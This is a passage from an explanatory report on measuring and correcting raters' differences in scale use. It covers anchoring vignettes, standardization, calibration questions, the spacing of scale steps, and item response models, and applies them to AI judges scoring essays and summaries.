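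Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people's reports of their cognitive and physical functioning in England, and rejected both. To test vignette equivalence, they checked whether the perceived gap between pairs of vignettes varied systematically with people's characteristics. It did, which shouldn't happen if everyone perceives the same levels. Passing this test wouldn't prove the assumption, because the gaps would also stay the same if one group perceived every vignette as healthier than another group did by the same amount.

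To test response consistency, Bago d'Uva and colleagues used objective measures of functioning to estimate the thresholds people applied to themselves, then compared these with the thresholds from the vignettes. This comparison assumes that the objective measures fully capture how functioning varies with people's characteristics (*Slipping Anchor?*, working-paper version, 2009). A less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition, so the evidence against it is weaker for cognition than for physical functioning.

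Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, used a design that doesn't need objective measures. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health, and in a later interview rated vignettes that were really their own descriptions. If people use the scale the same way for themselves and for vignettes (response consistency), the two ratings should match, provided that the description captures the person's health and the health hasn't changed. The study found that response consistency held for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, either response consistency or the experiment's extra assumptions failed, and further analysis pointed more to the extra assumptions.

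Comparisons between countries are harder still. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* examined people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries and found that both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa, but not within others. A corrected difference can therefore still contain bias, which its usual margin of error doesn't include. Raw scores aren't a better choice, since they aren't adjusted for differences in scale use at all.

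Researchers have responded by changing the vignettes, the model or the order of the questions. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses vignettes about general health, citing evidence that such vignettes break the assumptions less often than ones about particular diseases. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried image vignettes in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* allows for some respondents perceiving a vignette less accurately than others. For example, a 20-year-old with perfect sight might be less accurate in judging how badly an older person sees.

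King and colleagues recommended asking people about themselves first and then showing the vignettes in random order. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested this in randomized survey experiments and came to prefer showing the vignettes first. Respondents who saw them first defined the scale more similarly. They also tried having people compare themselves directly with a vignette, which gave less consistent and less informative answers. Their results support putting vignettes first to reduce differences in scale use before they arise, but do not show that either assumption holds.

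### Sample answers as anchors

For raters of work, the natural anchor is a sample answer to the same task. This makes response consistency easier to achieve, because a survey respondent judges their own life and then a stranger's, whereas a grader judges other people's work both times. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a step in this direction by the international school survey PISA, which in 2012 asked students to rate invented mathematics teachers who differed in how often they set homework and whether they returned it before exams.

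The assumption can still fail if a rater recognizes the anchors and scores them with unusual care, or if the anchors differ in kind from the targets. Sunkavalli compared AI judges' severity, measured against human scores, on the Brazilian and English essays. Severity shifted between the two collections by −0.84 to +0.42 human standard deviations, depending on the judge. The collections differ in language, rubric and type of writing, so the cause is unclear, but anchors from one could not safely correct scores on the other.

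Vignette equivalence is the bigger worry, because humans and AI judges may value an anchor differently. Suppose the higher anchor argues well in clumsy prose. The human perceives its quality as 6, but the AI judge penalizes the prose and perceives it as 4. The judge then scores the anchor 7 instead of 8, so the target, which it scored 7.5, moves from position 3 to position 5. The human still places the target in position 3, so the raters' positions differ even though they agree about the target's quality.

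Surveys can tolerate some of this, because individual quirks partly cancel when hundreds of people in each country rate the same vignettes. A single AI judge may misjudge an anchor in the same way every time, so its quirks do not cancel. In the Brazilian data, judges' differences over particular essays were typically 59 points, almost as large as their differences in overall severity. With randomly picked essays as anchors, the differences over particular essays alone would leave a typical error of about 26 points in a severity estimate from five anchors, and about 13 points from twenty. A grading project therefore needs more anchors than a typical survey, even if it scores each one many times. These figures come from disagreements among AI judges, and disagreements between humans and AI could be larger.

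If humans and an AI judge rank the anchors differently, that is a clear warning sign, but a bias that affects every anchor equally is harder to detect. For example, if a language model wrote all the anchors and the judge prefers that style, the judge could overrate every anchor and then place students' work too low. Using real student answers as anchors reduces this risk.

The anchors also need suitable levels of quality. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) favors a mediocre system as the anchor when a judge compares each system's output with that of one fixed system. This fits the advice for surveys, since an anchor that nearly everything or nearly nothing beats provides little information.

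No published trial seems to have applied either version of King and colleagues' method to AI judges. The nearest experiment, in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), puts an anchor in the judge's prompt instead of correcting scores afterwards. The judge first scores an answer to a different question from the same category. The prompt then includes that answer and its score whenever the judge scores one of the four candidate answers to the target question. The experiment compares good examples, bad examples, one of each, and examples from another category. The technique could make the judge's scores more consistent across questions, but it gives the judge no information about the human scale, because the example's score comes from the judge itself.

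### Earlier scores in the prompt

Showing a judge earlier scores can also distort its scoring. Psychologists call this effect "anchoring", where people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies the score attached to a reference answer as one of three features of a scoring prompt that can bias a judge.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how AI judges respond when the prompt includes an earlier score for the same piece of work. They gave eight AI judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another also called the text a revision. The full version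 added an attempt number and an earlier score, which they drew at random from below the pass mark. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but it carried no information about quality.

| AI judge | Change in average score (points out of 5) | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
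| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares the full version with the plain one. Scores fell for every judge, and the 95% interval for the change lay entirely below zero for all but Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weakest on code reviews. Among the three Llama models, scores fell most for the smallest and least for the middle-sized one, so the effect did not shrink steadily with model size. The experiment used only low earlier scores, so it did not test whether a high one would raise a judge's scores. It also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

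The full prompt adds more than an earlier score to the plain prompt, and that score may not be the main reason the ratings differ. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full prompt. The effect was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27 points. Separating the effect of the earlier score from that of the other added text would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

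Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score does not reliably solve the problem. On the same summary, the full version lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard the extra information, and 0.63 points when the judge had to analyze each criterion before scoring. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for prohibited content, a task that uses categories instead of scores. On messages that an earlier classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label.

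The simplest protection for a project that uses anchors is to score each anchor and target in a separate call, with the same prompt and no earlier scores. Suppose a judge gives two anchors 3.6 and 4.4 and would give a target 4.1, which is between them (position 3). If only the target's prompt contains an earlier score, and the judge shifts as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on average, the target gets about 3.4 and falls below both anchors (position 1). Scored examples in the prompt might still help an AI judge, as seeing the vignettes first helped Hopkins and King's respondents. But the judge may then use the scale differently, so the project has to score the anchors again with the new prompt before using them to correct the judge's scores.

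## Correcting shift and stretch

Anchors show which two pieces of work a target falls between. Converting the target's score into a measure of quality also requires estimating the rater's shift and stretch, which are a and b in the straight-line model. The simplest method estimates both without anchors.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

Standardizing gives every rater's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

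z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have standardized each rater's scores for years. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) collected three scores from 1 to 100 for each translation, standardized them by rater, and averaged them for each system. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) still standardizes, although its raters mark errors instead of giving overall scores.

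In the running example, both the human's and the AI judge's scores for the five answers become −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, without anyone needing to know a or b.

Standardizing works here only because both raters scored the same answers. Suppose the judge instead receives a batch that is 2 points better, with qualities of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. It scores them 7, 8, 8.5, 9 and 10, which standardize to the same five numbers as before. An answer of quality 6 now gets +0.5 if the human scores it and −0.5 if the judge does. Standardizing treats the batch's higher quality as leniency in the rater. If the answers in a batch are very similar, it treats their narrow range of scores as a small stretch in the rater and exaggerates the differences between the answers.

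The translation researchers reduced this risk by shuffling the translations so that each rater scored a similar number from each system. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional raters checked the same number of text segments from each system, but their total error scores still ranged up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. Standardizing can remove such differences in overall severity, but it can't correct for the rater in that study who hardly ever used the category for awkward style.

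Subtracting each rater's mean is unreliable when batches are small, even with random assignment. If the quality of the work has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average quality of five random pieces has a standard error of 0.9 points. The subtraction adds that error to the scores even when the raters all score alike. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

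Standardizing also removes the absolute level of the scores, so a pass mark of 6 has no equivalent on the new scale. *ELQA* (2022), which had people rate answers to questions about English, explains that an average z-score shows only whether raters scored one source of answers higher or lower than the others they saw. This was enough to compare three AI systems with two kinds of human answer, but not to show whether any of the five was good.

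### Using anchors of known quality

Anchors keep the level. Suppose a rater gives a score of 6 to an anchor of quality 2, and a score of 9 to an anchor of quality 8:

b = (9 − 6) / (8 − 2) = 0.5

a = 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5

quality = (score − 5) / 0.5

A target that this rater scores 7.5 therefore has quality 5.

The division by 0.5 also doubles any error in the target's score. If the rater gives 8 instead of 7.5, the corrected quality is 6 instead of 5, so an error of 0.5 becomes an error of 1. With a stretch of 0.25, it would become an error of 2. This is a problem with raters who compress the scale, unless they compress their errors too. If a rater misjudges quality by 1 point and then halves every difference, the error in the score is 0.5, and the correction only restores it to its original size. Compression doesn't shrink a slip in choosing the number, so the correction makes that error larger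 than it was.

Errors in the anchors' scores also distort the correction. If the lower anchor gets 6.5 instead of 6, the estimated stretch falls to 0.42 and the target's corrected quality to 4.4. The distortion is larger when the anchors are close in quality. With anchors of quality 4 and 6, the same 0.5 error in the lower anchor's score halves the estimated stretch, and a piece of quality 8 that the rater scores 9 gets a corrected quality of 10.

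### Calibration questions

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) applies the shift-and-stretch model to surveys about happiness. Its calibration questions should have the same true answer for everyone. Half are short vignettes about memory, access to information and crime. The other half are visual, and respondents judge how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on the map of an invented continent. Pictures leave respondents less room than vignettes do to fill in details from their own lives.

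In 2022, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. After quality checks, the main sample had 3,358 Americans. Each answered 33 questions about well-being and 18 calibration questions, using a slider from 0 to 100. The calibration questions came in sets of three, one each at a low, medium and high level, because measuring a rater's stretch requires answers at different levels.

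Nobody knows how dark a circle "really" is on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model takes the average respondent's answer as the common scale. For person i and question q,

answer = (aᵢ + bᵢ × level) + (deviation for question q) + error

where the level is what the average respondent would answer in the same situation. The part in the first brackets is general scale use, which a person brings to every question. The deviation is question-specific scale use, such as a reluctance to give high numbers for happiness in particular. Across the sample, a averages 0 and b averages 1.

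Because people who start high on the scale tend to have less room to spread out, a and b are correlated. Benjamin and colleagues therefore measure the shift at about 60, where it is unrelated to the stretch:

general scale use = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (level − 60)

The standard deviation is 7.9 points for shifters and 0.29 for stretchers, so about 95% of people have a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6. Someone with a shifter of +8 and a stretcher of 0.7 would answer 82 where the average person answers 80 (2 points too high), but 54 where the average person answers 40 (14 points too high). Age, income, education and other measured characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so correcting by demographic group would miss most of the variation.

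General scale use, the part that carries over from one topic to another, accounted for roughly three-fifths of the differences in scale use in a longer survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, so correcting only for it leaves a large part in place. Vignettes about the topic itself could capture the rest, but the doubts about how people read them would apply again. People's average answers on well-being correlated .39 with their average answers on the vignettes, but only .12 with those on the visual questions. The higher correlation could mean that the vignettes capture more of the relevant scale use, or that happy people imagine happier lives for the characters.

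For essays or exam answers, it is safer to calibrate raters with sample work of the same kind than with pictures of circles. Sunkavalli's AI judges changed in severity between the Brazilian and English essays, and their severity may differ even more between circles and essays.

### What the correction changed

Benjamin and colleagues do not recommend correcting individual answers. Even with 18 calibration questions, the average standard error of a person's stretcher was 0.27, nearly as large as the real variation between people. Some estimates are close to zero, and dividing by them produces absurd results. Dividing by the stretcher also magnifies the part of the survey's error that the stretcher does not shrink. That part has a standard deviation of about 16 points on a scale of 100, which would grow to 32 points for a typical person with a stretcher of 0.5.

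Instead, the researchers correct averages, variances and relationships across the whole sample. The table shows some of the results from the estimators they recommend.

| Result | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life satisfaction | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Life satisfaction: married people compared with those never married | +9.7 | +8.9 |
| Freedom from anxiety: married people compared with those never married | +4.7 | +3.1 |
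| Life satisfaction: each step up in religious attendance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Freedom from anxiety: each step up in religious attendance | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Variance of life satisfaction | 662 | 274 |

The correction matters more for anxiety than for life satisfaction because demographic groups differ more in how they use the scale around the average anxiety answer. Freedom from anxiety averaged 54, while life satisfaction averaged about 67, where the groups use the scale in much the same way. The largest change is the fall in variance, but only about a fifth of it comes from differences in scale use. The rest comes from removing random error.

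As a check, the survey asked people to rate their height on the slider and also to give it in feet and inches. If the two answers matched perfectly, the slope between them after standardizing would be 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is encouraging, but part of the rise would occur even if everyone used the slider identically. The corrected version divides by a standard deviation with random error removed, and this smaller divisor makes the slope steeper.

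Two economists reviewed the paper in November 2025 for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2025). Both rated it 95 out of 100. Alberto Prati objected that the evidence relies on many calibration questions, while most surveys would have room for only two or three. Caspar Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples, and a comparison with existing methods. The authors replied that they would consider how few questions are enough as they finished a revision, which will add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative panel. The revision does not seem to have appeared yet.

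In grading, each student needs a correct individual score, so correcting only the averages is not enough. But an AI judge, unlike a survey respondent, can score hundreds of anchors without getting tired. For a rater as noisy as the survey's respondents, cutting the standard error of the stretch from 0.27 to 0.05 would take about 525 anchors. A steadier judge would need fewer. The main expense is having people score the anchors first to establish their quality.

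### Is scale use linear?

The correction assumes that one rater's scores are a linear function of another's. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by plotting one demographic group's average answers to the 18 calibration questions against another's, and the points lay close to straight lines. The same was true of individuals in the longer survey.

A project can run a similar test by adding a third anchor. If scores rise in a straight line with quality, the rater who scored the anchors of quality 2 and 8 as 6 and 9 should give 7.5 to an anchor of quality 5. Suppose the rater scores it clearly higher, at 8. A single line through the outer anchors would still convert a target's score of 7.5 to quality 5, but a line through the lower two anchors converts it to 4.25. Above the middle anchor, the rater's stretch is only 0.33, so an error of 0.5 in a score becomes an error of 1.5 in the estimated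 quality.

Passing this test doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. If every rater squeezes good work into the top few points in the same way, their scores are comparable, but moving from 8 to 9 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem undermines most comparisons of average happiness, because answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" have an order but the distances between them are unknown. In an earlier presentation (2015), they stress that the problem remains even if everyone uses the scale identically, so correcting for differences between raters does not solve it.

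For example, if one AI system produces two answers that both score 6, and another produces answers that score 4 and 9, the second has the higher mean, 6.5 against 6. But if scores of 4, 6 and 9 stand for qualities of 3, 6 and 8, the second system's mean is 5.5 and the first is better, even though the order of the individual answers hasn't changed. Relabeling the scores without changing their order cannot reverse the means if one system has at least as large a share of its answers at or above every score, and a larger share at some, but many real comparisons don't meet this condition. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings about happiness and concluded that none follows from the order of the answers alone.

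How uneven are the steps in practice? Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the scale's points along a line, spaced as they had understood them. The researchers summarize the unevenness with an index:

C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

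C is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. C averaged between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the adjustments. Three other methods gave mostly similar or lower figures. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear, but "mildly" understates the problem if the distances between scores matter. On a scale from 0 to 10, C is about 0.17 if five of the ten steps are 1.5 points wide and the other five are 0.5. Points left at their random starting positions would have given an average C of about 0.3. However, careless placement also raises C, so people may use the scale more evenly than the index suggests.

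Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how this affects research findings by reproducing 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some order-preserving relabeling of the scale. With C at no more than 0.20, the share fell to about 25%, and almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level changed sign. The sizes of the estimates were much less secure. On average, the estimated effect of unemployment was between two and five times that of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, depending on which plausible relabeling they used.

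Bond and Lang are right that the order of scores alone doesn't settle many comparisons of averages, but reversing a well-supported comparison usually requires a more unevenly spaced scale than people seem to use. When raters score work, a clear difference between two averages is probably reliable, but a claim that one system improved twice as much as another is not, unless someone has checked the spacing between scores. Kaiser and Lepinteur studied people rating their own lives, and an AI judge could space its scores quite differently.

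### When the distortion could be anything

Sometimes there are no anchors and no reason to assume that the raters' scales are linearly related. Many researchers hold that the only usable information is then the order in which each rater ranks the pieces. If two raters have each scored a different piece, neither has ranked anything, and it would seem that we can only guess which piece is better.

Wang and Shah prove that it is possible to do better. In their setting, pieces are randomly assigned to raters. Each rater turns quality into a score by an unknown rule, which an adversary may choose freely as long as better work always gets a higher score.

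Simply choosing the piece with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss. If one rater's lowest score is above the other's highest, that rater's piece always wins, and it is the better piece only half of the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule avoids this problem. Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring piece with a probability that grows with the gap, d, between the scores:

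probability = (1 + w) / 2, where for example w = d / (1 + d)

Take two answers of quality 4 and 6, with the human and the AI judge from the running example.

| Who scores what | Human's score | AI judge's score | Gap | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gets the better answer | 4 | 8 | 4 | 90% |
| Human gets the better answer | 6 | 7 | 1 | 25% |

The average is 57.5%, compared with 50% for always choosing the higher score. Leniency widens the gap between the two scores when the lenient rater scores the better answer, and narrows it when that rater scores the worse one. A wide gap is therefore slightly better evidence than a narrow one, even for someone who doesn't know which rater is lenient.

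The advantage can be tiny. If the judge's scores were all 50 points higher, the rule would choose correctly 50.03% of the time. The method also wastes information when the raters already agree. Two raters who both report quality exactly would score the answers 4 and 6. The rule would choose the better answer only 83% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always be correct. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss when one rater was biased, and roughly a quarter fewer when neither was.

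Wang and Shah show that if raters' distortions can take any form, the usual methods of comparing means or medians are not guaranteed to beat a coin toss, however many people score each piece. Pairing the raters at random, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. They also extend the result to ranking many pieces when each rater scores two. If every possible true ranking is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores can beat any method that uses only each rater's ranking.

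The result depends on random assignment, and it only gives a choice between two answers. It doesn't measure the quality of either one, so it can't be used to decide whether an answer passes. Two anchors provide far more information if a straight line relates the two raters' scales. In the example, they would put both answers on the human's scale and identify the better one every time, apart from errors in the scores.

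## Item response models that include the rater

Item response models give the probability of each possible score, whereas corrections for shift and stretch treat a score as a point on a continuous line with no top or bottom. The models estimate the quality of each piece and how each rater uses the scale together, from one table of scores, so nobody needs to know any anchor's quality beforehand.

### The many-facet Rasch model

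The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the original model for tests with right and wrong answers. The many-facet version adds other influences on a score, including the rater. For two neighboring scores, k − 1 and k, it assumes that

log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold for k

All the terms on the right are in logits. A criterion is difficult if high scores on it are rare, as with factual accuracy in a set of careless summaries. The threshold for k is the quality at which scores k − 1 and k are equally likely, for a criterion of difficulty 0 and a rater of severity 0. Each extra logit of severity multiplies the odds of the higher score by e^−1, or about 0.37, at every step of the scale.

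Suppose two raters score a piece of quality 1 on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1 and no separate criterion term. Each possible score has a weight, and the chance of that score is its weight divided by the total of all three. The weight of a 0 is 1. The weight of a 1 is e raised to the first log-odds, and the weight of a 2 is the weight of a 1 times e raised to the second log-odds.

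| | Rater of severity 0 | Rater of severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of 1 over 0 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| Log-odds of 2 over 1 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Weights of 0, 1 and 2 | 1, 7.39, 7.39 | 1, 2.72, 1 |
| Chances of 0, 1 and 2 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| Expected score | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The extra logit of severity lowers this piece's expected score by 0.40 points. It would lower the expected score of a piece of quality 4 by only about 0.08 points, because both raters would usually give that piece a 2. The effect of a fixed difference in logits therefore depends on the piece's quality, so subtracting a constant from the scores cannot fully correct for it. Scores near the top of the scale also carry less information, and a piece that gets the top score from every rater has no finite quality estimate.

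### Raters who discriminate more or less sharply

In the basic Rasch model, raters differ only in severity. The graded response model also lets them differ in discrimination, which is how sharply their scores respond to quality:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

When discrimination is 1, this is the threshold model from the start of the report. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that high discrimination means little random noise in the rater's impression of a piece's quality. Stretch is a separate property that depends on how closely the thresholds are spaced.

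Here are the expected scores of three raters who share the thresholds −1 and 1 but differ in discrimination:

| Discrimination | Piece of quality −1 | Piece of quality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.48 |

The rater with a discrimination of 2 is the most severe of the three on the weaker piece and the most lenient on the better one. The ranking of raters by severity therefore depends on the level of quality at which they are compared.

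Followers of Rasch don't let discrimination vary, because they want comparisons between pieces not to depend on who did the scoring. If one rater scores two pieces on the same criterion, the Rasch log-odds for the two differ by the difference in quality, since the severity, difficulty and threshold cancel out. If discrimination varies between raters, that difference is multiplied by a number that depends on the rater. In a Rasch model, two pieces with the same total from the same raters on the same criteria also get the same estimate of quality. Other item response models can give them different estimates. *Position* (2025), on theories of AI capability, points out that two AI models with equal accuracy on a test can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different discrimination.

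Sachdeva and Boudol explain that this tradition also expects the data to fit the model. If a rater's scores don't fit, that is a reason to investigate the rater, the criterion or the concept being measured, not to add a parameter.

In practice, items and raters differ in how well they discriminate. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a few benchmark questions separate strong AI models from weak ones sharply, while many barely do. Likewise, a statistical model that leaves out differences between raters gives someone who scores almost at random as much influence as a careful expert. But adding parameters for these differences makes the estimates less certain, especially in small data sets. Stanford AIMS Lab advises keeping a term only if it changes the conclusion of interest, such as a ranking or a reliability figure.

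The graded response model estimates a rater's discrimination largely from how closely that rater's scores follow everyone else's. If ten AI judges on a mixed panel overlook a flaw that two humans notice, the humans will seem to discriminate poorly and will lose influence. A Rasch model is therefore the safer starting point for panels of humans and AI judges. The graded response model can then be used to check whether allowing unequal discrimination would change the result.

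### Which overlaps link the raters

Neither model can compare two raters whose scores have no connection. Suppose four people, A to D, score 100 answers between them.

| Who scores what | Can all four severities be compared? |
|---|---|
| All four score every answer | Yes |
| A and B score 1–35, B and C score 36–70, C and D score 71–100 | Yes, but A and D only through B and C |
| A and B score 1–50, C and D score 51–100 | No, only A with B and C with D |
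| The same, but all four also score ten shared answers | Yes, with a precision that depends on the ten |

The third design gives every answer two scores but splits the raters and answers into two unconnected networks. Using the same rubric for both does not connect them, because the criteria would look equally difficult whether raters A and B are lenient or scored better answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per piece but stress that repeated scoring isn't enough without overlap between groups of raters.

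Software may still estimate a severity for every rater in a disconnected design. If it assumes that all the qualities come from one normal distribution, it treats the answers in the two halves as equally good on average, which is safe only if they were assigned at random.

Shared questions can link test-takers, just as shared answers link raters. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) compares students who took AI-generated exams with students whose exams used questions from standardized tests. It puts both groups on one scale by including their pre-test answers in the same model.

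### Placing AI judges on a human scale

If human scores are meant to define the scale, researchers can estimate quality from those scores alone, then hold it fixed while estimating the AI judges' severities. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. Nine AI models rated 70 of these comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. The researchers fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values from the human data and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds.

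Higher scores in this study mean more hateful, so a less severe rater tends to rate the same item as more hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human. GPT-5.4 was closest at −0.18 logits, Claude Opus 4.6 was at −0.49, GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B was lower still. At −0.76, a model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers are about 2.1 times those of a human with a severity of 0. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation of .52).

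This approach needs good human estimates but few anchors. If every anchor resembled the piece of quality 1 in the earlier example, 50 scores would give a standard error of about 0.23 logits for a rater of severity 0. That is enough to detect a severity of 1, but not to distinguish GPT-5.4 from the human zero point. Real standard errors are larger because this calculation assumes the anchors' quality is known exactly.

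Fixing the human values also assumes that the AI judges' ratings reflect the same differences in quality. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the scale from the nine models' ratings alone, the comments ranked in much the same order as in the human data, with a rank correlation of .92. The question difficulties matched less well, with questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide much further from the rest than they were for humans. A single severity figure averages over such differences, but interaction terms between rater and question can reveal them.

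### Fifteen raters of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings that OpenAI collected for its summarization research. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, which included AI systems, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

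Their version gives each rater a separate set of thresholds, so that it can detect centrality as well as severity. In the three-score example, moving the thresholds from −1 and 1 to −3 and 3 raises the chance of a middle score from 47% to 87%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. (One passage in their paper links avoidance of the extremes to closely spaced thresholds, which is the wrong way round, but the measure itself is correct.)

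Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had very widely spaced thresholds for many systems, which indicates a strong preference for scores in the middle of the scale. Most other raters often gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence, so a rater who avoided the top of the scale could lower a system's average considerably.

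The ranking of the systems changed with the method. T5 had the highest average raw score of the AI systems, followed by a system trained on human-written news summaries and then by a larger system trained with human feedback. A statistical model that accounted for the criteria but not the raters moved the human-feedback system up to second place. The many-facet model ranked that system and a smaller one trained with human feedback above all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

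The analysis does not establish this, because it fits the model to each system separately. Each fit needs a convention to set its zero point, and the paper does not state which one it used. Suppose two systems are equally good, with an average quality of 1. The raters of the first have severities of −0.5 and 0.5, and those of the second have severities of 0.5 and 1.5. If each fit sets the average severity to zero, the estimated severities are −0.5 and 0.5 for both pairs of raters, and the second system's estimated quality is 0 instead of 1. The model then corrects for differences between raters within each system, but not for one system having stricter raters than the other. Setting the average quality to zero in each fit would be no better, since all 19 systems would then have the same average quality.

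The zero points would match if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions. But then rater severity would have affected all the systems about equally and could hardly explain why the ranking changed. Most raters did score all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so lenient scoring of particular systems is a less likely explanation.

Each fit also had few summaries linking its raters. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, an average of about 20 per system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also count different summaries of the same article as overlap, but the model gives each summary its own quality, so scoring different summaries of one article does not link two raters.

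Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint fit with the system as an additional facet, but they could not estimate the model. This is probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system's effect by 1 and lowering the quality of all its summaries by 1 would change no prediction. A joint fit without the system facet would avoid this problem. It would estimate one set of rater severities from all the summaries, and the researchers could then average the summaries' qualities by system. Until someone does this, the results are good evidence that rater 10 needs attention but weak evidence about which system is best. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept.

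### Seven AI judges and four versions of a prompt

Choi and colleagues use the graded response model to examine one AI judge at a time. They give each judge four versions of every scoring prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words. The model treats the four versions as four raters, each with its own thresholds and discrimination, but all four share one quality value for each piece. This value reflects only how that judge rates the piece, so it can be stable and still be wrong.

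The seven judges, all since superseded, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama 4. They scored summaries, dialogues, chatbot replies and AI-generated images on 20 combinations of task and criterion. Choi and colleagues calculated four diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | How they calculate it | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt consistency | Find how much quality varies among pieces with the same score, then how much that figure changes across prompts | 0.10 or less is acceptable |
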